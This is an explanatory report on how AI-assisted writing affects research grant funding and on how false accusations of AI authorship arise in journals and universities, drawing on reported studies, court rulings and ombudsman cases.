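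An executive order requires US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, so researchers looking up these rules now need to search for both terms. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (23 October 2026) uses the existing legal definition of AI under the new name, so a future notice about "SI" in applications would cover the same software.

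### Why are funders receiving more applications?

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected figures from 12 funders and published them in *Nature* in April 2026. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025. If both figures cover the same programmes, applications grew by about a third in 2025. The increase since 2022 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

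Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part. A researcher who can draft an application in two days rather than two months may well submit more of them. But the main evidence is the timing, and other things also changed after November 2022. Rees and Wilsdon say in the article itself that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" whether or how AI use is linked to the changes, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

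Applications for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, for example, rose from 10,360 in 2024 to about 17,000 in 2025, and the success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%. The European Commission, which runs the programme, attributes the increase to researchers based outside the EU, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. Some of them may have been looking for alternatives to American funding, which became less certain that year. AI could also have contributed, because chatbots are especially useful to people writing long applications in a foreign language, but the new group of applicants would have increased the total without it.

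Applications can also increase because funders reject more of them. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it awarded halved. That period began well before ChatGPT existed. If UKRI had once received 100 applications and awarded 30 grants, it would now receive 180 and award 15, and the success rate would have dropped from 30% to about 8%. Most rejected researchers still need money, so they apply again, which lowers the rate further.

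Something similar may be happening at NIH. Its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 meetings of its advisory councils, which review applications before awards are made. By 8 September, NIH had received more than 35,000 for the January 2027 meetings, and the deadlines for small-business grants hadn't passed. But *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), by AAMC, the association of US medical schools, shows that NIH also made significantly fewer awards in 2025 and 2026 and took longer to make them. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 disrupted funding further. Researchers facing fewer and slower awards have good reason to submit more applications, whether or not they use a chatbot.

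Both records came after the cap and the AI rule took effect, so these measures didn't stop the growth. Without them, there might have been more applications. Reviewers now have less time for each application. Most NIH review panels discuss only 30% to 35% of applications instead of the usual half. Panels don't discuss applications ranked in the middle third, but these can still get funding.

The totals from 12 funders can't show how much of the growth is due to AI. Measuring that would require following individual researchers to test whether those who started using AI then applied more often than similar colleagues who didn't.

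AI may also be making applications harder to tell apart. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of proposals for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships now score below the quality threshold of 70%, compared with about 20% in earlier years. Some proposals scoring as high as 97 out of 100 got no money. Rees calls this "quality compression" and explains that AI improves the weakest writing while the best proposals have little room to improve. The explanation is plausible, but stronger applicants or more generous reviewers would have the same effect on the scores.

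### Do applications written with AI do better?

Failed applications usually stay confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with successful ones. Qian and colleagues obtained every proposal that two large US universities had submitted with a requested start date between 2021 and 2025, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. They added the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards. They used the mixture model to estimate the share of AI-modified sentences in each abstract. From 2023 on, the abstracts formed two groups, one with almost no AI text and one with around 10% to 15%.

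The researchers first measured how unusual each project was. They used software to convert every abstract into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that abstracts on similar subjects get similar numbers. They then calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts by that distance. A proposal at the 60th percentile is further from recently funded work than 60% of the agency's proposals that year.

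Abstracts with more AI text were closer to what the agency had just funded. An abstract at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness among NSF awards than one at the 25th percentile, and about 4 points lower among NIH awards. The researchers found the same tendency in the confidential proposals. They compared different projects by the same investigator, so the result can't simply reflect conventional researchers using AI more.

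To test whether LLMs just make different ideas sound alike, the researchers had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and measured them again. Their average distinctiveness hardly changed, which suggests that the projects themselves were more conventional, not only the prose. This doesn't show that AI made the projects more conventional. Investigators may use a chatbot to write proposals for routine follow-up studies and write the risky ones by hand, because those are harder to explain to a machine or more fun to write.

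At NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher, on average, for proposals by the same investigator (for example, 24% instead of 20%). The researchers found no statistically significant difference at NSF, but they had fewer than half as many proposals from there and could have missed a modest effect. NIH awards with high AI use also led to about 5% more publications in the first year or two, but not to detectably more of the most highly cited papers. The researchers found no such relationship for NSF awards.

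All these results are associations. Comparing investigators with themselves controls for talent, reputation and habits that stay the same over time, but not for differences between their applications. For example, someone might spend more time, and also use more AI, on the proposal they think NIH is most likely to fund. The researchers suggest that NIH's reviewers may favour incremental projects that look feasible, and that LLMs may help applicants write in that style, but they call this speculative. Two universities also can't represent all applicants, and an abstract shows little about how someone used AI in the rest of the application.

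The study can't show whether NIH's rule works, because researchers must have submitted nearly all of these proposals before it took effect. It also can't separate using AI to polish text, which NIH allows, from using it to draft text, which NIH may not allow. But if AI use causes the higher success rate, applicants who avoid it to be safe will be at a disadvantage against those who risk using it.

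### Are bans, disclosure or caps the answer?

Rees and Wilsdon call bans on AI in applications "impossible to enforce". In June 2026, Rees added that detection produces "a huge number of false positives", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). That is no longer true of the best detectors when people write without AI, but it may be true under a rule that lets applicants polish text with AI but not draft it. Rees also expects AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to write and submit applications, which would reduce the effort of making each additional application to almost nothing.

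Supporters of NIH's approach could reply that a rule can be useful without catching everyone, because an investigator with a five-year grant and a dozen employees has a lot to lose, as does the university that would have to cover the disallowed costs. This argument is strongest for the most blatant cases, such as 40 generated applications in one round, but the cap already prevents those. In other cases, the threat of penalties mainly discourages careful people, who can't be sure how much AI use is allowed.

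Disclosure is fairer, particularly if funders promise, as UKRI and Wellcome do, that the answers won't affect the assessment. Funders can also learn from it how their applicants work, which NSF said it wanted to know. But it doesn't reduce the number of applications, and experience at the medical journals suggests many people won't disclose AI use even on a compulsory form.

Caps reduce the number of applications, but researchers dislike them. On 16 April 2026, the ERC announced stricter limits on reapplying in 2027, to cope with the surge in demand. On 29 April, after many researchers had objected, ERC (2026) withdrew most of them. The older rule still applies to its main grants. Applicants who got the lowest score, a C, in the first step of the 2025 or 2026 competition can't apply in 2027, and neither can those who got a B in 2026. The ERC kept wider limits only for Synergy Grants, where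 a low score in one of the other main competitions now also excludes an applicant.

These limits discourage people from applying hastily, since a bad application means waiting a year or two to reapply. They make more sense when the scores are reliable. If reviewers can barely tell the proposals apart, a B may be partly bad luck, but the researcher still has to wait a year. NIH's cap avoids this problem, but it lets an investigator submit six poor applications every year.

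Since October 2026, UKRI has been introducing eight measures. For example, it will work with universities to limit applications where it expects too many. UKRI will also test letting its own staff reject weak applications before review. Rees complains that short-term fixes by funders often pass the work on to universities. If a university may submit only four applications to a funding competition, it has to choose them through an internal competition, and its researchers still write the applications that it rejects.

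### Lotteries, interviews and track records

If reviewers can't tell whether a proposal that scores 97 is better than one that scores 96, the funder could use a partial lottery, in which experts remove the weak proposals and the funder picks at random from the rest. Reviewers then don't have to invent reasons for what Rees and Wilsdon call "largely arbitrary choices". An unusual project that passes the screening also has the same chance as a fashionable one, which would matter if AI is making applications more conventional.

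The engineer Bram Nauta objects to replacing expert judgement with a lottery. In *Lottery proposals*, Nauta (2026) presents a spoof application for quantum chips that communicate through "coherent compassion waves" and bring about world peace. This example is a stronger argument against a pure lottery than a partial one, because a panel that is allowed to judge would reject the application. A more serious problem is that a lottery rewards people for applying often, which is easy when an AI system can produce an acceptable application in an hour. A funder that wants a lottery therefore also needs to limit how many applications each person can submit.

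Rees and Wilsdon would put less weight on the written proposal and more on the investigator, the team and their earlier research. An AI agent can write a brilliant plan for a drug trial even if the applicant has no experience of running one. Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders use AI to profile each applicant on measures such as the impact of their publications and the range of their methods, and to check whether their record fits the claims in the application.

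Judging applicants by their track records would favour people who have already had grants, as Rees and Wilsdon recognise. Researchers who have recently finished a doctorate or changed fields have short records, however good their ideas are. If AI helps people publish more papers without making the papers better, a funder that counts publications will still be measuring AI use, but in publication records instead of applications. Reading an applicant's three best papers would be more reliable, but it would take up reviewers' time, which funders are trying to save.

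Interviews are harder to delegate to a chatbot than written applications. UKRI bans generative AI in interviews and plans to use more in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. Like oral examinations of theses, interviews show whether people understand their own work, but they take too much time for any funder to interview 35,000 applicants.

UKRI will make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals, for competitions with many entrants. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of applications. However, the reviewers are also competitors, and those who used a chatbot to save time on their own applications may be tempted to use one for their reviews.

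UKRI is also testing whether AI could help assess applications. It will start by comparing an AI system's assessments of past applications with the panels' decisions. Agreement would show that the system can imitate the panels, not that it can pick the best research. Rees worries that if AI systems trained on the same work both write and review applications, funders will measure how well the software reproduces what they have rewarded before. A better test would compare the system's choices with what the funded projects went on to discover, but that takes years, and nobody can observe what the rejected projects would have found.

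## How do false accusations happen, and what protects the accused?

An accusation of AI writing usually starts with a detector score or someone's impression of the prose, and neither proves who wrote the text. The process fails when a referee, an editor or a university treats the suspicion as a finding and expects the writer to disprove it. Some writers can clear themselves with drafts and notes, but in many cases nobody can establish what happened, so the number of false accusations is unknown. Courts and ombudsmen have overturned some findings because the procedure was unfair, without determining who wrote the text.

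### An ecologist whose prose sounded like ChatGPT

In November 2023, the ecologist Elizabeth Wolkovich received the reviews of her paper combining results from plant-grafting experiments. One referee wrote in a 150-word review that the paper was obviously ChatGPT's work. The editor called the writing style unusual but didn't explain how. In a column for *Nature*, reprinted by Dementia Researcher as *Obviously ChatGPT*, Wolkovich says she didn't use ChatGPT to write any of the manuscript.

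She had better evidence than most authors would. She tracks her writing with Git, software that keeps a history of changes to a file, and her history included notes such as "Another 25 mins of writing progress!" She started collecting these records two days after the reviews arrived. But as she explains in the blog post *I've been mistaken for a chatbot* (2024), she never sent them, partly because she didn't think she should have to. The journal invited her to resubmit, and after talks with a senior editor she had a list of phrases to change, including her own "the tyranny of terroir", so that she would sound less like ChatGPT.

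The referee may not have meant this as a serious accusation, since the review added that there was nothing wrong with using help. But the journal allowed ChatGPT only if authors disclosed it, so the remark implied that Wolkovich had broken a rule. Outsiders have only her account of how she wrote the paper, but it is detailed, and the only evidence against it is an impression of style. Such impressions are easy to form, as when undergraduates in her lab thought ChatGPT might have written the review.

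In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, Mingay (2026) describes regularly referring students for suspected AI use before being falsely accused of it. Mingay wonders whether the ability to spot AI text is an "illusion".

According to AI Productivity's *NeurIPS 2026 Used an AI Detector to Reject Papers*, the researcher S. Berezin complained on LinkedIn that the conference had rejected a paper with a score of 69% from the AI detector Pangram without validating the detector on machine-learning papers. The article calls this score a probability, but the chairs measured the share of passages flagged, and they rejected papers at that level only if the authors hadn't declared AI use. The complaint has some force because the chairs had tested Pangram on just ten older papers, but it doesn't establish how the authors wrote the paper.

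### Referrals at Australian Catholic University

Universities deal with far more accusations. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC, reported that Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The figures came from internal documents, and Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called them "substantially overstated". She wouldn't comment on how many students the university had wrongly accused.

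The detector scored one paramedic student's essay as 84% AI. The student gave the university dozens of pages of evidence and asked for more evidence in return, but received only a copy of the essay without the detector's highlighting. ACU's integrity officers asked students for their notes and internet search histories, which Broadley said they no longer do. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she believes this contributed to her missing out on a graduate position.

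Broadley said ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any case based only on Turnitin's AI detector. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Perhaps lecturers referred students because of a score, and investigators dropped some of those cases after the students had been forced to defend themselves.

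The number of false accusations can't be estimated by taking a quarter of the 6,000 referrals, or 1,500, because ACU disputes the total and some referrals had nothing to do with AI. Some students whose cases were dismissed for lack of evidence had probably used AI, and ACU may have found others responsible who had not. In March 2025, ACU announced in *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) that it was turning the detector off, and told lecturers to support their referrals with other evidence.

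ACU was probably not unusual. Student advocates at the University of Melbourne told Farrago, a student magazine, that there was "a lot of panic" after Turnitin released its AI detector in 2023, and that many allegations were based only on the detector's score. They said staff training and policy changes in 2025 had improved matters.

### Two students who went to court

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay for a course on world civilization. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from a university support programme had helped him. The judge's ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), describes what followed. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. The professor gave it a zero and reported Newby, who denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both gave it a 0% chance of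 being AI-written. The university's integrity officer still found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026).

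On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline but can intervene if a decision is arbitrary or the university hasn't substantially followed its own rules. Marber found that the professor's email had undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also ignored the other detectors' results and given Newby no chance to consult an adviser. An appeal to the official who made the original decision was not meaningful.

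The judgment in Orion Newby's case doesn't decide who wrote his essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he didn't use AI to cheat. The essay's AI-detection scores, two of 0% and one of 100%, can't prove whether a person or AI wrote it. It's also unclear what Newby said about Grammarly, which can correct spelling or generate text. The professor reported that Newby admitted using it, while Newby says he denied using it to write the essay, and both accounts may be true.

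The University of Minnesota had more evidence against Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, and gave him a better chance to answer it. In August 2024, Yang took an eight-hour exam that allowed course materials but banned AI. According to the law firm summary *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (LCW, 2025), the graders thought his answers differed from his earlier writing and contained ideas the course hadn't covered. They compared the answers with ChatGPT's and found nearly identical examples and phrasing, including several exact matches.

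In a 35-page response, Yang denied using AI. At a hearing that November, he had an advocate and could present evidence and question witnesses. The panel of five staff and students unanimously found it more likely than not that he had used AI, and expelled him. Yang, an international student, also lost his legal right to stay in the United States. He appears to be the first student the university has expelled over AI, according to Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*.

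*U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel based its decision on Yang's irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, not on AI-detection evidence. The panel also trusted the graders' ability to recognize AI writing, but people who rarely use LLMs tend to lack that ability.

The matches with ChatGPT's answers are stronger evidence. Their strength depends on how many answers the graders generated and whether honest students using the same course materials would have produced similar ones. Yang's advocate tried to challenge the comparison by generating new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel "does not create new evidence". Refusing a surprise test mid-hearing is reasonable, but a fairer rule would let both sides run such tests beforehand and exchange the results.

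A federal court dismissed Yang's lawsuit against university officials on 31 October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld his expulsion on 2 February 2026. Neither court decided for itself whether he had used AI. The federal court considered whether the university had treated him fairly, and the state court also considered whether substantial evidence supported the panel's decision. It is unclear how much of the federal case he could refile. LCW says the court dismissed it without prejudice, which would let him refile, but *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) says the court dismissed one claim with prejudice. Some of Yang's other lawsuits were still open in February 2026.

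### Complaints to an ombudsman

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) without going to court. In July 2025, the OIA published case summaries titled *AI and academic misconduct*. One concerned an autistic student whose university had compared a suspect essay with the student's other work but hadn't shared all of that evidence or properly considered the student's planning notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. A detector had already flagged another of the student's essays, and the university had accepted that the student hadn't used AI in it.

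A different university relied entirely on an oral examination. It hadn't shown the student any of its evidence beforehand, and the examiners asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the assignment. The student also said the work was hard to remember after so much time. The OIA upheld this complaint as well.

In a third case, a student told examiners that they had used Google to find synonyms because English wasn't their first language. The university recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA checked the transcript and found no such admission. The university also hadn't asked for notes and drafts, which its own procedures required it to do. The OIA upheld only part of the complaint, because there was good evidence for a separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem,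 2026) uses the case to argue that British universities treat international students unfairly.

Nonexistent references are better evidence of AI use than style is, but they can have another explanation. One postgraduate was accused after Turnitin flagged an essay that contained them. The student blamed mistakes in recording a large number of sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university rejected this explanation without giving detailed reasons, then offered to reconsider the case after the OIA raised concerns. The summary ends there, so it is unclear whether the explanation was true.

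The OIA doesn't always side with the student. One student said in an oral examination that AI had helped to write their dissertation, although they hadn't acknowledged this on the declaration form. The university gave the dissertation a zero. The OIA found the decision reasonable because the university had considered the student's notes and replies and had made its AI rules clear. The OIA also rejected a complaint from an MBA student who had used a detector to argue that AI had written part of the feedback on a dissertation.

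### Why nobody knows how many accusations are false

Counting false accusations requires knowing who wrote each text. Researchers who test detectors avoid this problem by using documents from before ChatGPT, but disputed papers and essays are nearly always newer. A denial doesn't prove innocence, because people who used AI also have a reason to deny it. A university may drop a case only because the evidence was weak. A confession is more convincing, but a university can record one wrongly, as happened to the student who looked up synonyms.

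Most cases also stay private. Universities keep disciplinary records confidential, and people who settle have little reason to publicize their cases. The OIA reports in its *Casework note* that it still receives few complaints about AI, possibly because students are less likely to complain about a light penalty. Authors may not know that someone suspected them, since an editor can desk-reject a paper and give other reasons. People with good evidence are probably overrepresented in the cases that reach newspapers, so those cases can't be used to estimate what share of all accusations are false.

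Surveys can measure how an accusation affects someone more easily than whether it was true. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a study that asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a misconduct investigation. The anxiety in the title can affect guilty students and also innocent ones, who did nothing to cause it.

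### How a suspicion becomes a finding

A score of 100%, like Newby's, doesn't prove that a student cheated. A flag is more likely to be wrong when few of the texts being checked are AI-written, and even a correct score doesn't show that the student broke a rule.

Judgements of style are less precise and harder to answer. Wolkovich couldn't rebut the claim that her writing was unusual, because nobody told her what was unusual about it. Unusual writing is also strange evidence of ChatGPT use, since ChatGPT works by choosing likely words. People who expect AI text can find signs of it in almost any writing, whether awkward or smooth.

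Both kinds of suspicion do more harm when the writer has to disprove them. Adelphi's system apparently assumed that Newby was responsible unless he objected a second time, and ACU asked students to hand over their search histories. Writers who use Git can produce a detailed record of their work, but other honest writers may have no record to produce.

Several weak signs can look like strong evidence if an editor counts them as independent. Suppose a detector flags a manuscript, a referee finds the prose suspiciously smooth, and the editor notices that it is more fluent than the author's earlier papers. Suppose also that each sign is five times as likely if AI drafted the text as if the author did, and that the odds of AI drafting were 1 to 20 before anyone saw the signs. If the signs are independent, the editor can multiply:

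odds of AI drafting = 1/20 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 6.25

These odds correspond to a probability of about 86%. But all three signs may be reactions to the same fluent English. If the second and third signs add no evidence to the first, the odds are only 1/20 × 5 = 1/4, a probability of 20%. An author who had paid a good copy editor could easily have produced all three signs.

Yang's panel had a better mix of evidence because it could consider an irrelevant source and an inconsistent answer at a hearing, not just reactions to fluent prose. But graders who discuss the same exam script together shouldn't count as independent witnesses.

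### A flagged manuscript, step by step

Suppose the drug-trial paper goes to a journal that requires authors to declare using AI to draft text, but not using it to improve clarity. A detector flags most of the discussion section as AI-written, and a referee says the section reads like ChatGPT. The editor decides to investigate.

The editor first tells the author in writing which rule they may have broken, in this case by not declaring that AI drafted the discussion. If the letter only mentioned "AI use", the author might admit to polishing, which the journal allows, and the editor might take it as a confession. The letter includes the referee's comment and the full detector report, with the detector's name, version and highlighted passages. The OIA tells universities to share all relevant evidence, including detector reports. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance from the law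 firm Steptoe, adds that the accused should be able to challenge the detector's reliability.

Before running the detector, the editor should also have checked that it would keep the manuscript confidential. Yang complained that his university had unlawfully disclosed his data to ChatGPT and a detector. McKenzie (2025), in *Haishan Yang vs. University of Minnesota*, dismissed this complaint, partly because the exam answers in Yang's exhibits didn't identify him. A manuscript with unreleased trial results is more sensitive than those answers.

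The author then has a few weeks to reply. The editor asks for drafts, notes, version history and any saved chats, but doesn't treat a missing record as evidence of guilt. Wu Di, an editor at the Chinese journal *Keji Tongbao*, told China Youth Daily that the journal uses detector results only for reference. If it has doubts about a manuscript, it asks for the original data, images, analysis code and a statement of AI use.

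In this example, the version history shows the discussion section growing from 300 to 1,100 words over six weeks, in slightly awkward English, before nearly every sentence changes in one afternoon. The author's notes from before the first draft already contain the main argument. If such records are ten times as likely when the author drafted the section as when AI did, the odds that AI drafted it fall from 1:4 to 1:40. The numbers are invented, but they show why one independent record can outweigh several impressions of style.

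The editor still needs to know what happened that afternoon, so they arrange a short video call with the author. Following the OIA's advice on oral examinations, the editor tells the author what the call will cover, asks how they wrote the section and what it means, and allows for the time that has passed. The editor asks why the discussion mentions "readmissions" when the results count every return to hospital. The author explains that they asked a chatbot to improve the English and didn't notice that it had changed the meaning.

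The editor now has to decide whether it is more likely than not that AI drafted the section. The OIA describes this standard for universities, and Yang's panel used it too. Here the answer is no, and the author broke no disclosure rule. But the investigation did find an error that the detector score could not have revealed, so the author has to correct "readmissions" and check the other edited sentences against the earlier draft.

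The result could have been different if the whole section had been pasted in at once and the author had no notes and couldn't explain the argument. The paste alone wouldn't be enough, since people often draft in one program and paste into another. If the editor found against the author, the decision letter should explain what persuaded the editor, why the author's reply didn't, and why a lighter penalty wouldn't do.

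Any appeal should go to someone who took no part in the original decision, such as another editor or the publisher's integrity team. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) draws the same lesson for universities from Newby's case. Accused authors need this protection at least as much as students do. Journals don't have to publish anyone's paper, so a rejected author has few grounds to sue.

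### What it costs to demand certainty

Careful procedures also protect people who did hide their use of AI. Glynn (2024) analysed 768 examples of suspected undeclared AI use in the academic literature, most of them recognizable by typical chatbot phrases. Authors who delete these phrases leave much less evidence, so if journals acted only on near-certain proof, they would mostly catch careless people.

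Concealed use is probably common among students too. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, cites Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of the Australian submissions it checked between October 2025 and April 2026 involved some AI, and that 10% were more than 80% AI-written. These figures include uses that lecturers allowed, and they come from the same kind of software whose results falsely accused students dispute. But even if the figures are much too high, universities can't be catching more than a small part of the undeclared use.

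This harms honest people. Students who write their own essays compete for grades with students who don't, and referees spend unpaid evenings on papers that their authors may not have read. Investigations also take time, when editors have less to spare. Yang Pingping of IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, said in October 2026 that submissions had risen 55% in three years, while the share fit to send to reviewers had fallen from 63.5% to 44.5%, according to China Youth Daily.

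To see what a stricter standard of proof would do, suppose a journal investigates 100 manuscripts. Its editors are 95% sure that the author concealed AI drafting in each of 20 manuscripts and 60% sure in each of the other 80, and these estimates are accurate.

| Standard of proof | Findings against authors | Correct | Wrongful | Concealed use missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 100 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
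| At least 90% sure | 20 | 19 | 1 | 48 |

The stricter standard spares 32 innocent authors but misses 48 guilty ones. Which standard is better depends largely on the penalty. Asking an innocent author to add a declaration or rewrite a paragraph is annoying, but retracting their paper or expelling them from a doctorate can end a career. Journals and universities could therefore respond mildly when the evidence is moderate and keep severe penalties for cases where they are nearly sure.

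They could also give people a reason to admit what they did. The student who told examiners about using AI for a dissertation complained to the OIA about getting no credit for honesty. A lighter penalty for those who confess early would uncover some concealed use without lowering the standard of proof. But the reduction would have to be small, or innocent people might confess to avoid six months with "results withheld" on their transcripts.
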